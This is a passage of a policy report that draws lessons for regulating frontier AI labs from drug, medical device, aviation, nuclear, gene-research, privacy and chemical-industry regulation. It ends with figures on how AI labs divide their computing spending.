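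Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new chemical entities, drugs made of a single compound that nobody had sold before. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, he assumed that each year companies close part of the gap between the number of drugs they want on the market and the number already there:

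$$n_t = k\,(N^*_t - N_{t-1})$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of new drugs in year $t$, $N_{t-1}$ is the number introduced up to the year before, $N^*_t$ is the desired number, and $k$ is the share of the gap between $N^*_t$ and $N_{t-1}$ that companies close in a year. The desired number depends on prescriptions sold and spending on doctors about two years earlier. Peltzman fitted the model to data from 1948 to 1962 and found that companies closed about two thirds of the gap each year. Using later figures for prescriptions and doctors, he calculated that companies would have introduced 41 new drugs a year in the period after 1962. This was about 25 a year more than they did introduce, and he attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

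The model reproduces the ups and downs before 1962, including a fall from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. But that fall happened without any new law, which is a reason to be cautious about Peltzman's estimate. The estimate depends on a recovery that the model predicted from only 15 years of data.

In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected that his method counts anything else that changed after 1962 as an effect of regulation. Researchers may have used up the easier discoveries of the 1950s. Thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects in Europe, had made companies and doctors more careful. Toxicology had also improved, and companies might have run many of the new tests anyway to protect their reputations.

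To address this, they compared the United States with Britain, where companies had access to the same science and thalidomide had harmed patients directly. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 but didn't require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. They measured each country's research productivity by dividing the number of new drugs its laboratories had discovered and introduced by the industry's research spending about five years earlier. The table sets this measure at 100 for 1966–70.

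| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

Productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain over the 1960s. If everything except regulation affected both countries equally, American regulation accounts for the remaining factor of two. A regression gave a similar answer. For the years after 1960 it has the form

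$$\ln\frac{N}{E} = c - 0.85D - 0.15T$$

where $N$ is the number of new drugs, $E$ is the earlier research spending, $c$ is a constant, $D$ is 0 before the amendments and 1 afterwards, and $T$ counts the years since 1960. The figure of 0.15 is the British rate of decline, which the regression imposes on American data as the effect of everything but regulation. The amendments then multiplied the cost of each new drug by $e^{0.85}$, or about 2.3. Other versions gave factors down to 1.8. Regulation accounted for more than a third of the total rise in cost.

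Britain is an imperfect control. Its own rules tightened in 1963, and British companies developed many drugs with American buyers in mind, so American rules probably raised their costs too. Both problems would make the estimate for American regulation too low. The British figures also include only two years before 1962, so one or two unusual years could distort the comparison in either direction. But British productivity fell much faster than American productivity in the early 1970s, around the time Britain began to demand proof that drugs worked, which further suggests that the requirement mattered.

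The doubling is a better guide than Peltzman's estimate, and it is still a very large effect. Neither study settles whether the law was worth it. Peltzman thought patients lost more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, and put the net loss as equal to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. His article did not cover the law's specific effects on safety.

The source of the extra time matters for AI. Grabowski and colleagues, using data they acknowledge are crude, report that the average FDA review lengthened from 7 months before 1962 to 27 months after 1967. They estimate that over roughly the same period, the whole process, from first spending to sale, lengthened from 3.5 years to 8. Slower reviews therefore account for 20 of the 54 extra months. The other 34 were added earlier, during development, although better science and greater caution would have added some of them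 without the law.

Having to produce evidence before the FDA would approve a drug seems to have delayed drugs more than waiting for the FDA's review did. AI laws in force in 2026 don't contain such a requirement, but Amodei's proposed assessments before training and internal use would come close. A drug company knows what kind of evidence it needs, because a trial can compare patients who take the drug with patients who don't. There is no equally accepted test for whether a model will behave safely once thousands of copies are in use. A regulator that demanded proof might therefore hold a model back for a long time, or accept weak evidence and delay it very little.

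### Reviews with a deadline

The drug industry and patient groups complained for years about slow reviews. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates. By 2008 it promised to decide on 90% of applications within 10 months, or six months for drugs that met an urgent need. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Congress hadn't dropped the requirement for evidence, so much of the earlier delay evidently came from too few staff and too little pressure to decide.

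The faster reviews may have let through more unsafe drugs. In 2008, Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues published a study that found drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to turn out dangerous. The FDA found errors in the data. Carpenter corrected them, though he insisted that the agency's own records also had errors, and reached the same conclusion. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved close to a deadline, 15% later received the FDA's most severe warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs.

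Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few drugs could noticeably change the result. Difficult applications may also take longest to review and so reach the deadline more often, in which case the deadline would account for less of the result. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reports that Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, told reporters the agency wouldn't approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse.

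In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues returned to the question with a longer run of data. They found that approvals cluster just before deadlines and that drugs approved then have more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may happen because staff who are short of time give too little attention to the last steps, such as deciding what the label should warn about and how to manage known risks. The evidence is observational, but the explanation is plausible because an agency faces the consequences of a missed deadline immediately, while a bad approval may take years to be discovered.

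Reviewers of AI models would face the same pressure, probably worse, because the US government has only 30 days for its reviews and the EU's enforcement unit is small. A short deadline would limit the delay to a lab's plans, but staff might approve a model they didn't yet understand. The delay also depends heavily on what happens if reviewers miss the deadline. Under the pre-1962 drug law, a company could sell a drug if the FDA didn't respond in time. Under a similar rule for AI, an understaffed agency would delay a lab very little.

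### The first device of its kind

Regulators treat the first product of its kind differently from later ones. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) examined approval times for high-risk medical devices in the United States. The first device of a new kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than those that followed. The delay cost the pioneer at least 7% of the total cost of bringing the device to market. Earlier studies of drugs had found the opposite, that pioneers had the advantage.

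Stern found that pioneers' longer wait for approval had little to do with how new their technology was. Waits were shorter when the FDA had published objective guidelines on what an application should contain. Pioneers seem to have waited longer largely because neither they nor the agency knew what a good application looked like. Small companies were also less likely to be pioneers, which fits with delay being harder on companies that are short of money.

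A frontier lab seeking approval for the first model above some capability threshold would have to work out with the regulator what evidence was sufficient, and competitors could then copy the answer. This would slow the leader more than its followers and shrink its lead, perhaps by enough to make some labs prefer to come second. Regulators could reduce this problem by publishing their criteria early, but they would first have to know what evidence to ask for.

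*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examined cases in which the FDA relaxed its rules for medical devices. It compared types of device that the agency had moved to a lighter category with similar types that it hadn't. Devices in the strictest category generally need clinical evidence and approval before sale. In the middle category, a company usually has to show only that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. When the FDA moved devices from the strictest category to the middle one, patent filings and applications rose by 140% to 315%, mostly because of smaller and less experienced companies. Serious injuries and malfunctions didn't rise significantly.

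The number of serious incidents fell when the FDA moved simpler devices from the middle category of regulation to the lightest. Rogers attributes this partly to lawsuits, because FDA clearance had given manufacturers some protection against them, and large companies that lost this protection had more reason to prevent accidents. An AI law that let a lab use its approval as a defence in court could similarly give the lab less reason to be careful.

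These results don't transfer easily to frontier models. The FDA relaxed its rules for soft contact lenses and other established products after years of use had shown how they fail, but a frontier model is new by definition. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) estimated that American testing requirements for devices were about as strict as they should be, given both what doctors learn from the tests and the drawbacks of waiting. Europe, which required less testing, could have gained from more. So a rule that slows products can still be worth having, and a regulator can loosen it as the product becomes familiar.

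### Boeing's employees as inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify the design of an airliner before airlines can fly it. It has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the work on its behalf. Boeing pays the authorised employees who work there, but they are supposed to judge designs as the FAA would. Safety checks therefore happen during normal engineering work, and a designer can get an answer without waiting for the FAA.

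The Boeing 737 MAX shows how badly things can go wrong when a manufacturer's own employees act for the regulator. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The House transportation committee's final report in 2020 found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test, but nobody told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

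The FAA could have refused to certify the MAX, but that power was of little use when the agency didn't hear about the problem. Boeing's checks had become a company routine, run by people whose managers wanted the aircraft finished on time. This is the closest case in these industries to symbolic compliance, but that description would be too harsh for the whole system, since engineers with delegated authority had helped certify many safe aircraft.

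AI companies share this weakness, since they choose their own evaluators. METR is much more independent of Anthropic than these engineers were of Boeing, but a government that relied on the companies' own staff to certify models would repeat an arrangement already known to be flawed.

The 737 MAX crashes slowed Boeing far more than careful certification would have. The FAA grounded the MAX in the United States for 20 months. Congress then gave the agency more control over the Boeing employees who do certification work on its behalf, and later versions of the aircraft took much longer to approve. Boeing launched the largest version, the MAX 10, in 2017 and planned to deliver it from 2020, but it still had no certificate at the end of 2025. Technical problems, such as an engine part that could overheat, caused some of that delay.

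### A monthly limit on the 737

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to repair rivets and closed it without four bolts, and that Boeing had no record of the job. The FAA responded by limiting Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month until it was satisfied with the company's quality control. Boeing had planned to reach about 50 a month.

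The FAA's limit on Boeing's 737 production is the closest thing in these industries to a literal speed limit, but for most of its first year it didn't determine how fast Boeing built aircraft. Boeing delivered 396 aircraft of the 737 family in 2023 and 265 in 2024, or 22 a month, although some of them came from storage. In 2024 Boeing slowed the line to deal with defects, and then a strike of more than seven weeks stopped production that autumn. The limit mattered more in 2025, when Boeing reached 38 a month and had to wait for permission to go further. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October, after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines, and Boeing planned further increases of five aircraft a month.

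Boeing changed its factory work in ways that a simple cap wouldn't have required. It had often moved unfinished aircraft along the line for workers further down to finish, which made mistakes like the missing bolts more likely. It cut back on this practice, gave new workers more training, and stopped accepting fuselages from its main supplier until inspectors there had cleared them of defects. The FAA put more inspectors in the factories and tracked measures with Boeing, including hours spent on rework and the number of jobs still unfinished when an aircraft moved on. Boeing needed good results to get a higher limit, so its managers had a commercial reason to fix these problems.

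A lab might react similarly if a regulator tied permission for larger training runs to the lab's record on security and monitoring. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily in August, when it held back its largest run until it had improved its safeguards. Deciding what to count would be harder for an AI regulator than for the FAA, which can easily track how many aircraft Boeing builds because each one needs its own certificate before delivery. AI capability has no comparable unit, and computing power is only a rough substitute.

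The 737 limit also applied to production of a finished design. Boeing's engineers could still work on a better aircraft as fast as they liked, and the limit might have given them more time for it. An equivalent limit in AI would cap how much a lab could run existing models for customers, which would reduce sales but not restrict research. The 737 limit is therefore not direct evidence about limits on training runs or on research use of new models.

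Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, replaced only a small part of the lost output. Boeing's total deliveries fell by 180 between 2023 and 2024, while Airbus's rose by 31, from 735 to 766. Airbus had years of orders waiting but couldn't get parts or build factories quickly enough. An AI company could probably take over a rival's customers much faster if it had enough chips.

### Reactors before and after Three Mile Island

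On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission briefly stopped issuing operating licences and then demanded changes to equipment, control rooms, training and emergency plans, including at reactors already under construction. Reactors that entered service around 1970 had typically taken five or six years to build, while many that opened in the 1980s took ten or more.

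A long delay is expensive even if the builder does no extra work, because a utility pays interest on a reactor for years before it sells any electricity. If a builder spends money evenly over $T$ years at an interest rate $r$, each dollar of construction has cost

$$\frac{e^{rT}-1}{rT}$$

dollars by the time the reactor opens. At 10% interest, that comes to about $1.30 after five years and $1.72 after ten, so doubling the construction time raises the bill by about a third. A lab waiting for permission to start a training run would also have money tied up in chips, which lose value quickly. But it could use the chips for smaller experiments or rent them out in the meantime, while a half-built reactor is no use for anything else.

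The American nuclear boom was already ending before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, many of them before the accident. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and construction costs had been rising for years.

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. In the United States, costs were already rising steeply for reactors finished before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and reactors still under construction then became much more expensive. Costs rose less in France and fell in South Korea, which built similar reactors repeatedly. All these countries regulated nuclear safety, so regulation doesn't necessarily make reactors more expensive over time. Critics replied that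 the Korean figures came from the industry and weren't independently audited, and that the study's measure excludes interest, which makes up much of the cost of delay.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, breaks down the cost of building American nuclear plants. Indirect expenses, such as engineering services and supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the increase from 1976 to 1987. The cost of the containment building, which is meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. In recent projects, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had assumed.

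These results conflict less than they appear to. The international comparison shows that a country can regulate reactors without the American rise in costs, and the breakdown shows that much of the American rise had causes besides safety rules. Neither shows exactly how much of the rise regulation caused. Supervision, for example, is an indirect cost, but a site needs more of it when a rule change forces engineers to redo finished work. The two reactors that Georgia Power and its partners began building at Vogtle in 2013 had a newer type of licence meant to settle safety questions before construction. They still opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, largely because of incomplete designs, poor management and the bankruptcy of the main contractor.

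Changes to requirements during construction probably did the most to delay nuclear plants after 1979. AI is less exposed to this problem because a training run lasts months and a lab can change its plans for the next one. A data centre takes longer to build, but safety rules for models wouldn't normally require anyone to rebuild it. However, a lab could face a small version of the same problem if a regulator added tests while the lab was preparing a model for approval.

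After the accident, the commission also expanded its programme of resident inspectors, so that at least two worked full-time at each plant. They can enter the control room and attend meetings without an invitation. Embedded evaluators at AI labs have a similar role, but resident inspectors work for an agency that can order a reactor to shut down.

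## Industries under moratoria, conduct rules and voluntary codes: gene research, data privacy and chemicals

Nobody needs a licence to train a frontier model, and in 2026 AI companies are restrained mostly by promises, published policies and rules of conduct. Industries with similar arrangements may therefore be a better guide than medicines, aircraft or nuclear power. In gene research, scientists agreed among themselves to stop certain experiments, and a government later stopped paying for others. The European Union (EU) set rules for handling personal data and fined companies that broke them. American chemical companies wrote a code for themselves. Most of these restraints changed what people did, but the chemical code seems to have changed very little.

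### Seven months without certain experiments

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working on a hybrid that contained DNA from a monkey tumour virus. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, after he lectured about it at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about eighty people discussed the possible hazards over beer until midnight.

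In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes the first as creating self-copying pieces of DNA that carried genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the second as joining self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. Other work with recombinant DNA, the term for these combinations, could continue.

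The halt lasted about seven months, ending in February 1975 at a conference in Asilomar, California, where scientists met with lawyers, doctors and journalists. They agreed that researchers should plan containment into every experiment and match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. Most experiments could then go ahead under suitable precautions.

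Berg later maintained that scientists everywhere had observed the moratorium. Nobody inspected laboratories to check, but he was probably right, because the field was small and its members wanted to publish, which they could hardly do with results from a forbidden experiment. The letter's signers also included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique and stood to lose as much as anyone from a pause.

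In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar principles. The guidelines banned a few experiments and set four levels of physical containment for the rest. A university that ignored them risked losing its grants. The NIH substantially relaxed the guidelines about two and a half years later, in January 1979, after further research suggested the early fears were exaggerated, and relaxed them again over the next few years.

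Some scientists had expected precautions to slow them down. At an earlier Asilomar meeting in 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that safety measures would reduce the number of grants and lengthen the search for ways to control cancer, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. The race to make human insulin in bacteria gives some idea of the burden on researchers. In 1978 a Harvard team went to a high-security laboratory in England to make its attempt, because the guidelines required the strictest containment for work with the natural human gene. Genentech, a young company in California, instead built the gene from chemicals. Synthetic DNA wasn't subject to the same restrictions, and Genentech announced its success that September.

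Harvard's attempt failed because of contaminated samples, so the guidelines alone didn't decide the race. But the episode illustrates a general problem with restraint, because the rules made one route to insulin slow and inconvenient while another stayed open. Society got the insulin at about the same time as it would have without the rules, and this was a good outcome because the synthetic route was also safer. If a frontier AI lab finds a way around a restriction on training, the new route may be just as dangerous.

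The moratorium also depended on scientists' habit of publishing. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares Asilomar with the Biological Weapons Convention, a formal treaty between states that took effect a month after the conference. The Soviet Union secretly breached the treaty for years by running a very large weapons programme. The treaty provided for no routine inspections, and weapons scientists don't publish. Frontier AI labs also keep their training methods secret, so in this respect they are more like a weapons programme than the university departments of 1974.

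### When the funder stops paying

Influenza researchers tried something similar in 2012, after two laboratories had made H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. The natural virus had killed more than 60% of the people in recorded cases but rarely spread between people. Researchers announced a 60-day pause on such work, but it lasted more than eight months while they argued about whether and how to continue, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. The pause overran because it had been easier to agree on a date than on the conditions for starting again. The same could happen to Anthropic's pretraining delay, which Amodei has left open to extension.

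On 17 October 2014, after several biosafety lapses that year, the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier for mammals to catch through the air. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the pause covered every federal agency, so a scientist turned down by one agency couldn't simply apply to another. The head of an agency could exempt work that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

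When the pause ended, Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, said that it had stopped 21 projects and that his agency had made exceptions for ten of them. So about half of the projects eventually continued, and the other half lost up to three years. The pause did affect research, though in very few laboratories. The government lifted it in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of individual proposals, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes.

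That review includes checking whether a safer experiment could replace the risky one. Evans (2018) argues in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* that this question is too narrow, because quite different experiments can serve the same values. For example, a project that makes a virus more contagious might have no exact replacement, but a government that wants to protect people from influenza could spend the money on vaccines. An AI regulator would face a similar choice when a lab asked for an exemption from a pause. If the lab only has to show that no other experiment would answer its question, it will usually succeed.

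A funder can easily enforce a pause on the research it pays for because it knows which projects those are and can withdraw the money. But it cannot stop a laboratory that has other funding, and frontier AI labs don't depend on government grants. The nearest equivalent in AI would be control over access to large numbers of advanced chips.

### Did a privacy law remove a million apps?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. Companies may launch a product without asking permission, but they must protect personal data, have a lawful reason for using it, and let people see, correct or delete their data. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to 4% of their yearly revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

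*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked the availability and use of 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store each quarter from 2016 to 2019, estimating use from the number of ratings. In this data, the store had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and lost almost a third of them during 2018. About 100,000 apps had normally disappeared each quarter, but 600,000 did around the time GDPR took effect.

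These numbers exaggerate what users lost. The apps that left had accounted for only 3.3% of use on average, and many had probably been more or less abandoned. Janßen and colleagues thought the fall in new apps mattered more. They compared apps launched before and after the law, allowing for the time it took them to notice each app, and found a coefficient of −0.639 on the logarithm of the number of new apps. That is a fall of

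$$1 - e^{-0.639} = 47.2\%.$$

The law seems to have discouraged good ideas almost as often as bad ones, which suggests that developers could not reliably predict which apps would succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%. Use of each new generation of apps, relative to the number of Android users, fell by 45.3%, nearly as much as the number of new apps. Using a model of how people choose apps, Janßen and colleagues estimated that users would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they got from the store.

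The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group of apps unaffected by the law. In the year after the law, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 37.7% to 50% of apps from developers in six countries outside the EU. Janßen and colleagues concluded that the law had affected developers worldwide, but the figures would also fit a cause unrelated to Europe.

Google had begun removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store, and researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) concluded that the study had largely measured the effect of those removals. The number of apps in Google's store dropped by almost 117,000 on a single day in late March 2018, about two months before the law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store shrank by only about a tenth.

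Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policies but thought the timing ruled them out as an explanation. They also noted that apps requesting sensitive information left nearly twice as often as others (29.7% against 15.6% within a quarter), and that the apps that left had received few updates. Neither fact does much to rule out Google's policies, because Google was removing apps that had no privacy policy or were out of date, which would produce the same pattern.

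The fall in new apps is better evidence, because launches halved in Apple's store as well. Launches started to fall before May 2018, perhaps because developers were preparing for the law or because something else had already discouraged them. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. So the law probably discouraged new products, though there is no good estimate of how many. The figure of a third of all apps is much too uncertain to use as a forecast for AI.

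### Less data, at almost the same cost

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) has a better comparison. It uses records from a large cloud provider to compare about 16,000 European firms with about 16,000 American ones, allowing for trends that differ by industry and by firms' earlier cloud use. The two groups had followed similar trends before the law, so a gap that opened afterwards is fairly good evidence of the law's effect.

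In the second year after the law, European firms stored 25.7% less data and used 15.4% less computing than they would have if they had followed the American trend. Demirer and colleagues treated differences in logarithms as percentages, and an exact conversion gives about 23% and 14%. The effect on storage was twice as large in the second year as in the first, so an early assessment would have missed half of it. European firms may have accumulated data more slowly rather than deleting any.

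The fall in computing is interesting because the law is about data. Demirer and colleagues explain it with a model in which firms combine data $D$ and computing $C$, which cost $p_D$ and $p_C$ per unit. The law adds a proportion $\lambda$ to the cost of data, and firms then choose

$$\frac{C}{D} \propto \left(\frac{(1+\lambda)\,p_D}{p_C}\right)^{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how easily they can replace one with the other. They put $\lambda$ at 22.4% on average, and $\sigma$ between 0.32 and 0.44 before the law. With $\sigma$ at 0.4, a firm would use only about 8% more computing for each unit of data. Computing is therefore a poor replacement for data, and firms with less data to process needed less of it. A rule for AI could spread in the same way. A lab that has to cut back on one input, such as the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning, may have less use for others.

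The law hurt small firms more, raising the cost of data by about 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest fifth. This fits the argument that large companies can absorb regulation as a running cost. But the comparison leaves out multinationals, because they store data on both sides of the Atlantic, so it doesn't show how the law affected companies as large as Google. Demirer and colleagues expect the effect on multinationals to be smaller than the average they found.

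Total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, depending on the industry, because data is a small part of what firms pay for. Someone who looked only at costs could therefore have missed how much the GDPR changed firms' decisions about what data to keep.

The size of the penalty seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Authorities had publicly reported 1,730 fines. The largest was €1.2 billion, against Meta, and a quarter were below €2,000. Firms in countries with a reputation for strict enforcement cut their data slightly more than others, but the difference was within the margin of error. The measure of strictness came from an old survey of firms' beliefs, which may explain why it predicted so little.

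### A code that nobody policed

The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. In 1989 the American industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices, but companies chose their own targets and reported their own progress, and no outsider had to check the reports. When *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined the results, the association hadn't expelled anyone for failing to follow the code.

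King and Lenox used reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 factories between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry, to avoid blaming a company just because it is large or its product is hard to make cleanly.

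One study of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, found no evidence that members had improved faster than other companies. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong. These companies have more to gain from the reputation that membership brings, and nobody stopped them from joining and then doing little. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which leaves each company with less reason to make an effort.

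The comparison could hide a benefit if the code also helped companies outside the association. Members were supposed to advise their suppliers and customers, and they may have raised the standard the public expected of everyone. The chemical industry as a whole did get cleaner, but Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The industry replied that it had since replaced the old codes and introduced a security programme with outside verification. This sensible change suggests the original code was too weak.

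King similarly wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes have pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation behind them, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. For example, the nuclear industry's own association twice passed its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inspected the plants itself and in one case ordered a shutdown.

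### How compliance becomes symbolic

Sociologists use the term symbolic compliance for cases where an organisation adopts the policies and offices that a rule seems to require but does its work as before. The idea owes much to Lauren Edelman, who surveyed 346 American organisations for *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but didn't define it precisely. Employers responded by writing anti-discrimination policies and opening equal-opportunity offices, which visibly signalled good intentions whether or not they changed who got hired.

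Edelman thought employers were more likely to respond this way when laws are vague about what counts as compliance, regulate procedures more than results, and are weakly enforced. In later work she found that American judges had come to treat the policies themselves as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, so companies had in effect helped to decide what the law meant. Some of the people employers hired to run such offices took the job seriously and pushed for real change, and Edelman didn't claim that the offices were always just for show.

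Responsible Care had all the features on Edelman's list. Several AI laws have them too. They require a safety framework but let the lab decide most of its content. The voluntary White House accord is weaker than these laws. If courts begin to accept a published framework as proof that a lab took reasonable care, they will be judging labs by standards the labs wrote.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies keep such promises. Their sample was American factories subject to the federal air pollution law, some of which had joined a government programme for companies that find and report their own violations. Factories were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to follow through when they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because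 a manager who promises something only to avoid a penalty loses interest once the penalty has gone away.

Factories with poor records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (Government Executive, 2008) describes a related study by Toffel and Short, which found that accidental releases of toxic pollution fell at self-policing factories with clean records but found no such improvement at those with bad ones. Regulators also inspected factories less after they joined. AI carries the same risk, because a government might reward a lab's promises with less scrutiny, and the least careful labs would benefit most.

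### What kept people to the restraint

| Restraint | Who could check | Cost of breaking it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant-DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Other scientists | Reputation | Two types of experiment stopped |
| US virus funding pause, 2014–17 | Government funders | Loss of funding | 21 projects stopped, ten later exempted |
| GDPR, since 2018 | National authorities | Fines | About a quarter less data stored |
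| Responsible Care, 1990–96 | Nobody outside the industry | None in practice | No faster improvement among members |
| Self-policing of air pollution | Government inspectors | Existing penalties | Improvement at sites with clean records |

Outside checking is the clearest difference between Responsible Care and the other cases. The 1974 moratorium had no inspectors, but scientists would have learned of a breach when someone tried to publish. Penalties probably matter too, although the evidence on their size is weak and Short and Toffel's results suggest that threats can backfire. The cases are too few, and differ in too many other ways, to show how much each feature contributed.

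Voluntary agreements that rely on trust are easier with few participants. Eleven scientists could speak for much of the recombinant-DNA field in 1974, and perhaps half a dozen companies could do the same for frontier AI. But the GDPR changed how thousands of firms handled data without needing their agreement, so a law with real enforcement can work in a large industry too.

People are more willing to hold back from an activity when they have a good substitute for it, but holding back then slows them less. Biologists could accept the moratorium fairly easily because they had plenty of other experiments to do, and an AI lab that postpones pretraining can likewise work on reinforcement learning or smaller runs. Firms under the GDPR had no good substitute for data, and the law affected them more deeply.

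During Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, the previous model is a good substitute for the new one, so a promise between colleagues might be enough to make researchers wait. A lab would have more to gain by secretly breaking a legal wait of 90 days. Enforcing that rule would require someone outside the company who could read the usage logs and a government prepared to act on what they found.

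## Whether slower development would cut spending and revenue

A slowdown would directly reduce a lab's need for computing only in research and training. Inference would also fall if customers bought less once models improved more slowly. The effect on spending therefore depends heavily on how labs divide their computing among these uses, and some fairly good figures on that division now exist.

### How labs divide their computing

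The best available figures come from Anthropic's prospectus. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It spent $2.38 billion of that on serving paying customers and at most $640 million on free access to Claude. The rest, at least $5.93 billion, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

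The figures for OpenAI are rougher. Epoch AI used press reports of documents shown to investors to estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. OpenAI wrote those documents in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI spread the cost of its research computing over several years. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a roughly even split between research and training on one side and inference on the other.

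| Lab and period | Total spending on computing | Research, training and internal use | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | About 74% | About 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16 billion | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | At least 51% | At most 49% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | At least 66% | At most 34% |

After paying to serve customers, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. But customers' share of its computing was small partly because Anthropic didn't have enough chips. It told investors that customers had consistently wanted more computing than it could provide.

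Anthropic uses one shared pool of computing for all its work, so it could use chips it no longer needed for training to serve customers. While computing is in short supply, training less might not reduce its computing bill. This supports Hock Tan's expectation that Broadcom will keep selling chips as its customers move towards inference.

### How much demand a slowdown would remove

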